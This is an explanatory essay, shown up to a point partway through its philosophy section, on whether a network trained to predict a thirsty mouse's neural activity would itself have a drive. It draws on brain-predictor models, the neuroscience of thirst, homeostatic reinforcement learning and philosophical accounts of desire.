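# Whether a network trained to predict a motivated brain's activity would itself want anything

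## What a network trained on brain recordings learns to do

A brain predictor is an artificial neural network trained to predict recorded neural activity from earlier activity, from stimuli, from behaviour, or from a mix of these. Neuroscientists build brain predictors to run experiments on a computer that would be slow or impossible in a living animal, and some writers propose to copy whole minds the same way. But a brain does more than respond to pictures and sounds. It also has drives, internal states such as thirst that track a need and push behaviour towards meeting it. If a network predicts the activity of a thirsty brain very well, does the network want water? (To want something is, roughly, to have it as one's goal. Philosophers disagree about what that consists in.)

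An experiment might use mice that have had nothing to drink since the day before. Each mouse stands with its head fixed under a microscope, facing a screen and a small spout. Now and then a tone sounds, and a mouse that licks the spout after the tone gets a drop of water. Early in the session the mouse licks at once, but an hour later it has drunk enough and ignores the tone. Throughout the session, the experimenters record the activity of several thousand neurons, the video on the screen, the licks and the running speed. They then train a network, which gets no water and cannot drink, on these recordings until it can predict stretches of neural activity that were not in its training data.

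### What the recordings contain

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Electrodes record these directly from cells close to the tip. Most mouse data for brain predictors come instead from calcium imaging. The mice carry a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when calcium flows into a cell, which happens when the cell fires, and a microscope films the glow. This method records thousands of cells at once but blurs their timing, because the glow rises quickly and fades slowly. In people, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen and blood flow. It covers the whole brain without surgery, but the signal peaks about five seconds after a picture appears, and each measured point combines the activity of a very large number of neurons.

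None of these methods measures thirst directly. The mouse's thirst shows up in the data only through whatever effect it has on the recorded cells and behaviour.

### The training objective

Researchers set brain predictors two main tasks. In the first, the network receives a stimulus, such as a video, and has to predict the response. In the second, forecasting, it receives past activity and has to predict what comes next. One formula covers both:

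$$\max_\theta \; \sum_t \log p_\theta\left(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t},\, s_{\le t+1},\, b_{\le t+1}\right)$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the activity at the next time step, with one number per neuron, and $x_{\le t}$ is all the activity up to now. The stimuli are $s$, and $b$ is behaviour such as running or licking. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to what the recording contains next. The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum and heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. A pure forecaster predicts from $x_{\le t}$ alone, without $s$ or $b$, while a pure stimulus model leaves out $x_{\le t}$.

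Actual systems use variants of this. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, minimise

$$\sum_{i,t} \left( r_t^i - y_t^i \log r_t^i \right)$$

where $y_t^i$ is the recorded response of neuron $i$ at time $t$ and $r_t^i$ is the predicted one. This is the negative log probability of the recorded response if spike counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean $r$, minus a term that the network cannot affect. Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *POCO*, minimise squared error, which comes to the same thing as maximising log probability under a bell curve of fixed width. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalM*, chop each neuron's trace into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and maximise the log probability of the next piece, just as a language model does with words.

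Suppose a neuron fires five times after the tone when the mouse is thirsty, and once when it is sated. On a thirsty trial, predicting five spikes gives a Poisson loss of about −3.0, and predicting one gives a loss of 1 (lower is better). On a sated trial, predicting five gives a loss of about 3.4, and predicting one gives a loss of 1. The best network therefore predicts five when the mouse is thirsty and one when it is sated, and to do so it has to infer from earlier activity or behaviour whether the mouse is thirsty.

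The formula does not include water, food or survival. If the file records each drop of water, that record sits to the right of the bar, among the things the prediction depends on, and the drops themselves do not count towards the network's score. A session with two hundred drops can yield the same score as a session with a blocked spout. The network also cannot influence which of the two it gets, since the recording was over before training began. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the objective contains a reward, and training strengthens whatever brings more of it. A brain predictor gets the best possible average score when its probabilities match the real frequencies in the data. An internal push towards water could survive training only if it improved the predictions, or at least did not make them worse.

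### One step, many steps, and a loop through the world

The formula describes one-step prediction on real data. At every step the network receives the brain's recorded activity and predicts the activity at the next moment. It then receives the recorded activity for that moment instead of its own prediction, so an error at one moment does not carry over to the next.

In a rollout, a model uses its own predictions as its next inputs. Xu and colleagues test CalM this way by giving the network 40 time points of real activity from the start of a trial and having it predict the rest. Errors can build up during a rollout, so to prepare the network for them, they replace stretches of real input with its own predictions during part of the training. Duan and colleagues avoid this feedback by predicting 16 steps at once, but the error still grows with distance. For comparison, they also ran a basic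 model that uses its own output as input. On one zebrafish dataset it scored −0.88, where zero means doing no better than repeating the last observed value. Feedback may not be the only reason for the low score, because a model without it also scored below zero on the same data.

A rollout of the thirsty mouse's brain activity would start from a few recorded seconds, then generate activity typical of hearing the tone, licking, swallowing and losing interest. No water would be involved. If the predictions drifted, the simulated mouse could stay thirsty for hours or stop being thirsty without having drunk, because it would have no throat or bloodstream to correct the error.

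In a closed loop, the system's outputs change the world or body that supplies its next inputs. Someone could wire the predicted activity of the motor areas to a mechanical tongue at a real spout. Whether the next input describes a wet tongue or a dry one would then depend on what the network had just put out. Neuroscientists have more modest closed loops in mind. Duan and colleagues mention using forecasts to guide the control of neurons with light. Wang and colleagues mention "inception loops", in which researchers use a model to design an image, then show it to the animal to test whether its neurons respond as predicted. The weights can be identical in all three arrangements, so anyone describing what "the network" does needs to specify which arrangement they mean.

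### Five existing systems

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. They trained the shared core of their network on some 66,000 neurons from eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos. The network takes in the video, eye position, running speed and pupil size, and predicts each neuron's response. For a new mouse, the researchers freeze the core and fit only the smaller parts around it. They did this for the mouse in the MICrONS project, which combined recordings with a detailed map of the wiring in one cubic millimetre of cortex. For that mouse, the median correlation between predicted and real responses to unseen videos was 0.58 to 0.76, depending on the session, where 1 is the most a perfect model could reach given the noise in the neurons. Networks trained from scratch on a single session reached 0.48 to 0.65.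 The model also predicted responses to moving dots and other patterns that were not in its training data.

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), from the same research community, scales up to more than 2.3 million neurons in visual cortex, recorded from 73 mice over 323 sessions. Training hides different parts of the data (future activity, some of the neurons, the video, the behaviour), so that a single network learns both main tasks and many mixtures of them. Given one second of past activity, the 80-million-parameter version forecasts the next second with a correlation of 0.25 on single trials. Adding the video raises this to 0.34. These figures are not comparable with the higher ones from Wang and colleagues, because *OmniMouse* does not correct for noise. Making the network larger than 80 million parameters barely improved the predictions, while adding more data kept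 improving them.

POCO, a system by Duan and colleagues, only forecasts neural activity. It takes 48 time steps of calcium activity and predicts the next 16, up to about 15 seconds ahead, in larval zebrafish, mice and the worm *C. elegans*. Its score is the fraction by which its error is lower than that of a baseline that repeats the last value. When trained on many sessions together, it scored 0.53 and 0.44 on two zebrafish datasets and 0.42 on mice. On one of the two worm datasets, a plain network that treated every neuron separately scored higher (0.27 against POCO's 0.21).

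CalM uses recordings from eight mice, covering 286 sessions and 273,770 neurons in six brain regions, made while the animals performed a navigation task and chose left or right. On another mouse dataset, its forecasts correlated with the real activity at 0.28, level with POCO. Xu and colleagues also examined the numerical description the network had learned for each neuron. Neurons tuned to the cue and neurons tuned to the choice formed separate groups, although the training data had no labels for either. So a network can learn structure that matters to an animal's decisions from prediction alone. Thirst would be a harder test than a left or right choice, because it drifts over an hour and CalM works within one trial at a time.

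The largest published model of this kind for humans is Meta's TRIBE v2. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people who watched films or listened to stories, and trained the model on the 25 people with the longest recordings. It predicts fMRI from video, sound and text, without using past brain activity. On data from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice as well as the median participant's own scan did. Accuracy below the cortex was two to three times lower. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) explains that, by default, the model predicts the response of a population and does not adapt to individual subjects,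 so the effect of one viewer's hunger during a scan will mostly have averaged out. The original evaluation also left gaps within perception. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that it never checked the map of the visual field in early visual cortex.

### How much motivation is in the data

Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a "digital twin of human neural activity". d'Ascoli and colleagues more cautiously acknowledge that it treats the brain as "a passive observer of naturalistic stimuli" and does not yet model an agent that produces behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation with passive viewing. Most of the field models perception and records little about the body.

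| System | What the subjects were doing | Behaviour or bodily state the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Watching videos, free to run on a treadmill | Eye position, running speed, pupil size |
| Willeke and colleagues (OmniMouse) | Watching films, images and patterns, free to run | Running speed, pupil position and size |
| Duan and colleagues (POCO) | Mostly behaving spontaneously, without a task | None |
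| Xu and colleagues (CalM) | Navigating and choosing left or right | Turning speeds, decoded after the main training |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues (TRIBE v2) | Watching films, listening to stories | None |

None of these models receives a variable for thirst, hunger or the value of a reward. Pupil size and running do reflect arousal, but arousal changes for many reasons. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of their network that handles running and pupil size, accuracy in visual cortex dropped by only 2.8 per cent. A network can evidently predict these cells about as well as any current method with almost no information about the mouse's state. CalM comes closest to the thirsty mouse, because its animals had a task to perform. Laboratories commonly motivate mice for such tasks by restricting their water, so these mice may well have been thirsty, but the network receives only calcium traces.

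Stanford University launched its Digital Brain Project on 2 November 2026 to train a model of the human brain on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, and more than ten times the data behind TRIBE v2 in total. The team will combine a high-field fMRI scanner with a helmet that measures the magnetic fields of neural currents. According to Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026), the scanner locates activity well but times it badly, and the helmet does the opposite; in November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) announces ten campaigns, each on a new domain of mental function.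 In the first, people watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov*, a Slovenian news report, lists movement and decision-making among the processes to be studied later.

People usually care how their decisions turn out, so these recordings should reflect more motivation than recordings made during films. In *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, Daniel Yamins, one of the Stanford researchers, told Weiler that a digital brain would have no personality but that one could have it issue motor commands, "the brain equivalent of move an arm". In describing it this way, Yamins leans towards one view of what such a model would be.

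### Two answers

Suppose the data problem were solved and a network could predict the thirsty mouse almost perfectly, far better than any system does today. On one view, the network would want what the brain wanted. To predict this well, it would need an internal state that strengthens when the mouse goes without water, weakens when it drinks, and leads the network to predict licking when the tone sounds. On this view, thirst in the mouse is a state that plays the same role, so training would have produced thirst in the network too.

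The other answer is that the network only predicts. Given the first seconds of a recording from a sated mouse, the same network will predict a sated mouse's activity, with the same weights and no loss of accuracy. It is therefore a conditional simulator, a model that produces likely continuations of whatever it is given, with no fixed preference among them. Its apparent thirst depends on the input, and its score never depended on whether a mouse drank. Both answers are compatible with the training procedure. They disagree about how much of what thirst does in a mouse must be present in the network before the word "thirst" applies.

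## What a drive does in an animal, and what a predictor keeps of it

Thirst in a mouse is a loop through the blood, brain, mouth and gut. A brain predictor receives only the recorded parts of this loop, and how much of the drive it can reproduce depends on which parts those are.

### From the blood to the spout and back

A mouse that goes without water keeps losing it through its breath and urine, which raises its blood's osmolality, the concentration of salt and other dissolved substances. Most of the brain sits behind the blood-brain barrier, a tight lining of its blood vessels. Two small structures beside a fluid-filled cavity in the middle of the brain lack this barrier: the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023), neurons in these structures are the first to sense osmolality. Wang, Lv and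 colleagues (2023), in *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ*, trace this sensitivity to channels in cell membranes, including a sodium channel in the glia, the supporting cells around the neurons.

Both structures send signals to the median preoptic nucleus, a cluster of neurons in the hypothalamus that combines these signals and relays the result to many other brain regions. While the mouse looks for water, its brain also releases vasopressin, a hormone that conserves water by making the kidneys excrete less of it.

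Thirst seems to motivate drinking largely because it is unpleasant. In *Thirst-associated preoptic neurons encode an aversive motivational drive*, Allen, DeNardo and colleagues (2017) used optogenetics, which makes selected cells fire in response to light, to activate the median preoptic neurons that respond to dehydration. The mice pressed a lever for water, and they pressed faster when the stimulation came at a higher frequency. They also pressed a lever that only paused the stimulation. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* also concludes that thirst motivates drinking because drinking weakens an unpleasant state, which psychologists call drive reduction. The thirst signal leaves these regions by at least three parallel pathways, and its effect on behaviour can be separated from its effect on the heart and blood vessels.

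Drinking relieves thirst within a few minutes, before the gut has absorbed the water, as *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis* describes. Drinking inhibits neurons in the subfornical organ, and eating activates them. Yang, Wang and Oka (2021), in *Predicting changes in osmolality*, describe similar anticipation in vasopressin release, which changes before the blood does. So the brain makes its own forecast of the blood's state from signals in the mouth and gut, and the blood's actual state later corrects it. If the swallowed water never reached the blood, osmolality would stay high and the neurons that sense it would keep responding.

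The thirst signal also has to be present while the animal drinks. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) reports that mice licked about 508 times while light activated thirst neurons in their subfornical organ, compared with 3 times for control mice. An hour of stimulation that ended before water became available had no effect on later drinking. Certain hunger neurons, by contrast, affect feeding even after they stop firing. A network might therefore need only the current activity of the thirst neurons to forecast drinking, but it would need a longer record to forecast eating.

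### A change of state across the brain

The mouse experiment at the start of this report resembles a real one. In *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (2019), Allen, Chen and colleagues gave thirsty, head-fixed mice one of two odours on each trial. Licking produced water after the "Go" odour, which came on two thirds of trials, and nothing after the other. A mouse typically completed about 226 trials before it had drunk enough and stopped responding, and the researchers then recorded about 78 more. They used Neuropixels probes, thin shafts carrying many electrodes, to record about 255 neurons at a time, for a total of 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions over 87 sessions with 21 mice.

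In thirsty mice, the Go odour set off activity in olfactory regions within about 150 milliseconds and in every recorded region within about 300. The first lick came more than half a second later. In sated mice the same odour caused a brief, weaker response and no licking.

Neural activity already differed between thirsty and sated mice before any odour arrived. In 35 per cent of the neurons, the resting firing rate varied with whether the mouse was thirsty or sated, and slightly more neurons slowed down than sped up as the mouse drank. A simple linear decoder could distinguish thirsty from sated trials from one second of this resting activity in regions throughout the brain. In one olfactory recording it scored 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Allen and colleagues interpret thirst as setting the initial conditions of a dynamical system. On this interpretation, the same odour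 leads to a different path of activity because the brain starts from a different state. A network that forecasts the response to an odour has to estimate that starting state correctly.

They then tested whether thirst neurons cause the change. Once each of seven mice was sated, they used light to activate excitatory neurons in the subfornical organ. The mice went back to licking after the Go odour and stopped when the light went off. Among neurons whose firing had slowed as the mouse became sated, 67 per cent sped up, and among those that had sped up, 71 per cent slowed down. Decoders classified the mouse as thirsty from activity in orbitofrontal, insular and secondary motor cortex, but still as sated from activity in medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex. Allen and colleagues suggest that these last two regions have access to a memory of recent drinking, or perhaps to satiety signals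 from the body.

In ordinary sessions, thirst falls steadily with time, so a decoder could be detecting tiredness or slow movement of the electrodes instead. Neither would explain why, in this experiment, the thirsty pattern came back late in the session and disappeared again when the light went off. The result also separates the drive from the need, because these mice had drunk their fill and still worked for water. The experiment produced a brain state, thirsty in some regions and sated in others, that may be rare in normal life. A network trained only on ordinary sessions would have few examples, if any, to predict it from.

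### Reward as a fall in distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a mathematical account of what such a drive is for. They describe the body's state at time $t$ as a list of numbers $H_t$, such as blood osmolality, temperature and glucose. Each has a set point $h_i^*$, the value the body does best at. Drive is the distance from the set points:

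$$D(H_t) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| h_i^* - h_{i,t} \right|^{a} \right)^{1/b}$$

The exponents $a$ and $b$ control how sharply drive grows with distance. If an outcome such as a drink changes the body by $K_t$, its reward is the amount by which drive falls:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

With a single variable, $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A drink that moves the body by 3 units is worth 64 − 25 = 39 to an animal that is 8 units short of water, and 16 − 1 = 15 to one that is 4 units short. To an animal already at its set point, the drink is worth −9, because it overshoots.

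Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as possible, provided it discounts the future, meaning that it gives later rewards less weight. In discrete steps the proof takes one line. Let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a reward loses with each step of delay. Adding up the rewards gives

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} D(H_t)$$

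The animal cannot change $D(H_0)$, the drive it starts with, so it can raise the total only by lowering the distances in the second term. The early distances count most. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the rewards and punishments along the way cancel out, so the total depends only on the start and end points, and passing through dangerous states would not lower it.

The theory also covers behaviour that comes before any need. In one older experiment, animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature shrank. On the ninth day they received the cue without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, evidently because their bodies had begun to compensate in advance. A simulated agent with Keramati and Gutkin's reward also learned to compensate in advance. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium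 Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to dopamine signals in animals that lack salt.

The reward in this theory depends on $H$ and $K$, which describe the body. The brain has to estimate them, and Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates $K$ from the taste and feel of food or drink, which would fit the early relief of thirst. But an animal whose estimates are badly wrong will become dehydrated. A brain predictor can learn how neural activity changes as $H$ changes without having an $H$ of its own. Artificial agents can be built with one, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) extends the approach to deep-learning agents.

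### Where the drives come from

Keramati and Gutkin take the set points as given. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes which parts of the brain supply them. His *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* proposes that more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume exists only to run learning algorithms. This learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and amygdala. Its outputs are useless to the animal at first and improve with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Its circuits, specified by the genome, supply innate drives and send training signals to the learning subsystem. The thirst neurons of the median preoptic nucleus would belong to the steering subsystem.

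Innate circuits contain no information about spouts or tones, so Byrnes needs a way to connect them to what the animal has learned. As the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes proposes that "Thought Assessors" in the learning subsystem learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, for instance that the animal is about to flee. The steering subsystem can use these predictions when it computes rewards. A Thought Assessor has much the same task as a brain predictor trained on thirst neurons, but its predictions feed back into the circuits it predicts, and those circuits are connected to the animal's body.

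The main anatomical evidence comes from counts of cell types. Several groups published molecular atlases of the whole mouse brain in 2023, and Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, interpret the results in Byrnes's terms. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum contain enormous numbers of neurons but largely repeat the same types. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain far more distinct types for their size. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learning machine can grow by copying the same parts, whereas thirst, nausea and swallowing each need their own circuit. They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular cell groups in rodents produced thirst, itch or air hunger.

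The counts support the idea of specialised innate circuits deep in the brain, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the cortex starts out blank. The atlases also show great diversity in the thalamus, which Chen and Macosko include in neither subsystem. Their interpretation is not independent support for Byrnes, because they thank him for the idea and for help with the writing. Marblestone, who favours the theory, cites an earlier atlas from Chen's group as evidence but concedes that the theory is "far from validated in its details".

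A more basic objection comes from Zador (2019), who argues in *A critique of pure learning* that the genome encodes most animal behaviour through highly structured wiring present from birth. If this also applies to the cortex, the line between learning and steering is less clear. Cortical neurons in animals that have never seen anything can already respond to edges of a particular orientation, although spontaneous activity in the retina might have trained them. The steering subsystem is not entirely fixed either. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance change the relative strength of drives.

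The division matters for brain predictors because most of the mouse data come from the cortex. If Byrnes is broadly right, a network trained on those data learns from regions that drives act on, and hardly at all from the circuits that generate them. Allen and colleagues showed that thirst can still have a clear effect on cortical activity. But a network could learn to recognize that effect without learning how rising osmolality produces it.

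### Recorded, inferable or absent

In the most favourable case, the recording includes the drive signal itself. Allen, DeNardo and colleagues found that the activity of median preoptic thirst neurons falls gradually as a mouse works for water. A network trained on this activity would receive a measure of thirst and predict its next value. To do that well, it would have to learn that the activity rises over time and falls after a drink. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* (2022) uses fMRI to argue that in people, too, the median preoptic nucleus detects the need for water, and that large networks elsewhere then shape the intention to drink. It infers this order from statistical relations between regions. The nucleus is tiny and lies below the cortex, where TRIBE v2, for example, is least accurate.

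More often, the recordings leave out the thirst neurons but include other cells that thirst affects, so a predictor may be able to infer the drive from those. Stanford University's *Brain-wide Thirst Data* page offers the 2019 recordings on request, with firing rates in 10-millisecond bins, each neuron's region and the animal's behaviour. Someone could use them now to train a network to predict a thirsty mouse's brain activity. Since one second of resting activity reveals whether the mouse is thirsty, even a model like CalM could in principle detect thirst within a single trial. Combining the sessions would be harder, because each one covers only a few regions. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* describes how to integrate brain-wide recordings across many behaviours as an open question.

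The drive can also be absent from the recordings, either because thirst does not affect the recorded cells or because the processing has averaged its effect away. A network then does best by predicting the average response across thirsty and sated trials. For the neuron that fires five times after the tone in a thirsty mouse and once in a sated one, with half the trials of each kind, a network that can tell the trials apart has an average Poisson loss of about −1.0. A network that cannot should predict three spikes every time, which raises the average loss to about −0.3. This second network has no state that resembles thirst, and more training on the same recordings would not give it one.

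It is hard to tell which case applies to the large visual-cortex models. They can predict activity well with little information about the mouse's state, but the activity may still reflect that state. Allen and colleagues did not record from visual cortex, so their results do not answer the question.

### A mouse at a dry spout

A network that receives the drive signal directly can still be wrong about what relieves the drive. Let $n$ be an animal's thirst, which rises by 1 at each step. The animal licks a spout whenever $n$ is above 5, and each lick yields water that lowers $n$ by 3, for a net fall of 2 on that step. The spout always worked during training, and the recordings include thirst and licks but don't list water separately. Suppose the network learns these regularities perfectly.

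A rollout from $n = 8$ then gives 8, 6, 4, 5, 6, 4. Predicted thirst falls even though there is no water, because the network predicts licks, and in its training data thirst always fell after a lick. A real animal at a dry spout also licks, but its thirst goes 8, 9, 10 and keeps rising.

If the network instead made one-step predictions on a recording of that animal, it would predict 6 when the true value was 9, then 7 when it was 10. It would be wrong by 3 every time, whereas the error in a rollout is 9 after five steps.

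When the same network, with the same weights, starts at $n = 1$, it predicts no licking until $n$ reaches 6. Someone who saw only the first five values might conclude that it had no drive to drink.

An obvious repair is to make water delivery a separate input, $w$, which is 1 when a drop arrives and 0 otherwise. With $\ell$ equal to 1 for a lick and 0 for no lick, the network could learn any rule of the form

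$$n_{t+1} = n_t + 1 - c\,\ell_t - (3 - c)\,w_t$$

Here $c$ is the amount of relief that the network attributes to the lick rather than the water. The correct value is 0. But if every lick in the training data brings water and water never comes without a lick, $\ell$ and $w$ are always equal, so every value of $c$ fits the data equally well, however much of it there is. If a lick then brings no water ($\ell = 1$, $w = 0$) when $n = 8$, the predicted next value is 9 with $c = 0$, 7.5 with $c = 1.5$, and 6 with $c = 3$.

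Sessions with a dry spout would establish that $c = 0$, because they contain steps on which the animal licks, no water comes and thirst still rises by 1. Sessions in which water is delivered straight into the mouth, without a lick, would also establish this. After training on either kind of session, thirst in a rollout with the water input at zero climbs just as it does in the real animal.

| Situation | Thirst at successive steps |
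|---|---|
| Rollout, working spout throughout training | 8, 6, 4, 5, 6, 4 |
| The same network, starting sated | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Real animal at a dry spout | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 |
| Rollout with water input at zero, after training with working and dry spouts | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 |

Setting the water input by hand is an intervention, and the training data determine its effect only if licks and water sometimes occurred separately. Real recordings include some such cases. Allen and colleagues' mice occasionally licked after the wrong odour and got no water. In a real animal, water on the tongue and in the gut also changes neural activity, so a network could detect the difference between a wet lick and a dry one without a separate input for water. And a real mouse would eventually stop licking a dry spout, which the toy animal never does.

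The repaired network has a good part of the thirst loop, since one of its variables rises without water, falls with it and leads to predicted licks. But these predictions don't affect the water input, which stays at the value the experimenter chose.

### Whether a brain model needs a body

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, the lead author of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which covers how studying the brain could help make AI safer, debated a closely related question in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that they disagree about whether a network that forecasts neural activity well can also explain the brain, and whether such an explanation has to include the body. They planned to continue the debate on 15 November at the Society for Neuroscience's annual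 meeting.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that large models trained on neural recordings and video must consider each animal's body if they are to provide insight into biology. The brain receives information only through sense organs and acts only through muscles and other effectors, and each movement changes what it senses next. The body can also move without the brain. In one video, a dead trout's body undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock. A network trained on the movements of live fish might attribute to the brain what the water and the body do together. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, likewise favour "neuromechanical digital twins", which simulate the nervous system together with the body it moves.

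A plain predictor can forecast the next moment of neural activity without simulating a throat or a kidney, because the recording already contains the body's effects. In the toy example, the network makes no errors at one-step prediction while the spout works, but it fails once the spout runs dry. During a rollout, the network also has to supply the consequences of drinking itself, and if it has learned how water affects thirst, it has in effect learned a very small model of the body. Whether the model needs a body therefore depends on what researchers want it to do, and questions about drives usually concern cases where the animal stops getting water.

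The kind of body they add also matters. *Breaking the jar* describes most published virtual animals as little more than skeletons, to which several groups are adding muscles and sensors. These should help with walking or swimming, but for thirst, a single variable tracking the water in the blood would help more than a complete set of leg muscles. Akila Kadambi and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI systems in a paper described by UCLA Health (2026). They argue that these systems lack both a body that interacts with the world and an internal awareness of that body's states, such as fatigue or physiological need.

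CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) goes further than adding a body. It argues that even an accurate forecaster of neural activity does not by itself explain how behaviour arises, and calls for closed-loop models built around "a controller pursuing latent objectives", meaning goals that researchers cannot observe directly. Researchers who build such a model assume that there is a goal and use data to help determine what it is. Training a brain predictor requires no such assumption, so if the network has a goal, it must have acquired it by learning to predict.

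## What wanting is, and whether a predictor meets each account

Whether a network could acquire a goal by learning to predict depends partly on what it is to have a goal. Philosophers often begin by contrasting desire with belief. A belief should match the world, so a person whose belief is false should change the belief, whereas someone who wants water and has none tries to change the world to get some. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. The idea comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper should change what is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should change the list.

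A brain predictor resembles the detective because, when its forecast of the thirsty mouse's activity differs from the recording, training changes the network, not the recording. The resemblance weakens once someone wires the predicted motor activity to a mechanical tongue, because a prediction that the tongue will move then makes it move, much as an instruction would. But this works only for the lick, since a prediction that thirst will fall does not put water in the spout.

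The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that philosophers disagree about what direction of fit means. It may mean that the world ought to conform to a desire, or only that desires tend to cause what they are desires for. Philosophers also disagree about what else a state needs in order to be a desire, so direction of fit alone does not settle what wanting is. On some accounts, to want something is to see it as good, but these are hard to apply to rats and mice, which probably have no idea of goodness. Five other accounts apply more easily to a thirsty mouse, and they imply different answers about whether a network that predicts the mouse's brain activity wants anything.

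### Wanting as a disposition to act

On the most widely held account, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it, as when someone wants a mango but stays on the sofa because the shop is too far away. The account explains why watching people is such a good way to find out what they want. As Anscombe wrote, "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The condition about belief excludes tics such as stuttering, which a person has a tendency to do but doesn't do as a means to anything.

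Even so, the account seems to count too many things as wants. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player whose belief that serving a certain way will cause a double fault makes her so nervous that she serves that way. She does not want to double fault. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) starts from Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. He has only the disposition, and most people would hesitate to say that he wants the radios on.

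The thirsty-mouse predictor does not meet this account while it only outputs numbers. It may well contain the information that water tends to follow a lick, which might count as a belief on a loose definition. But it has no tendency to choose outputs because they would bring water. Suppose a laboratory released a drop of water whenever the network predicted an implausibly high firing rate for one neuron. A network trained only for accuracy would still predict the plausible rate.

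Giving the network a mechanical tongue at a real spout changes this, but how much depends on how flexible its behaviour is. If the system licks when its thirst variable is high and can do nothing else, it closely resembles Radioman. Suppose instead that the recordings came from mice that had also pressed levers for water, walked to a second spout and given up on a dry one, and that the network controlled a body capable of all this. If it then used whichever method worked at the time, a defender of the account would have little reason to deny that it wanted water. Freezing the weights, so that training no longer alters the network, makes no difference here, because a disposition can persist in a system that has stopped learning.

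Ruth Millikan and David Papineau defend a stricter version, on which a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions. This version avoids the problem of Stampe's tennis player, because beliefs about double faults do not have the function of causing them. It is also harder for the network to meet. Training kept the network's thirst variable because it improved the predictions, so the variable's function is to predict, even when a tongue is attached. That function might change if someone retrained the network on how much water the tongue collected.

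### Pleasure, and the difference between wanting and liking

Galen Strawson holds that there could be creatures that cannot act but still feel pleased or displeased at how things turn out, and he thinks we would credit them with desires. Some may exist, since a brain injury can remove a person's disposition to act. He defends a pleasure-based account, on which wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. This account fits thirst fairly well, since the mice that pressed a lever just to pause their thirst neurons were apparently getting away from something unpleasant.

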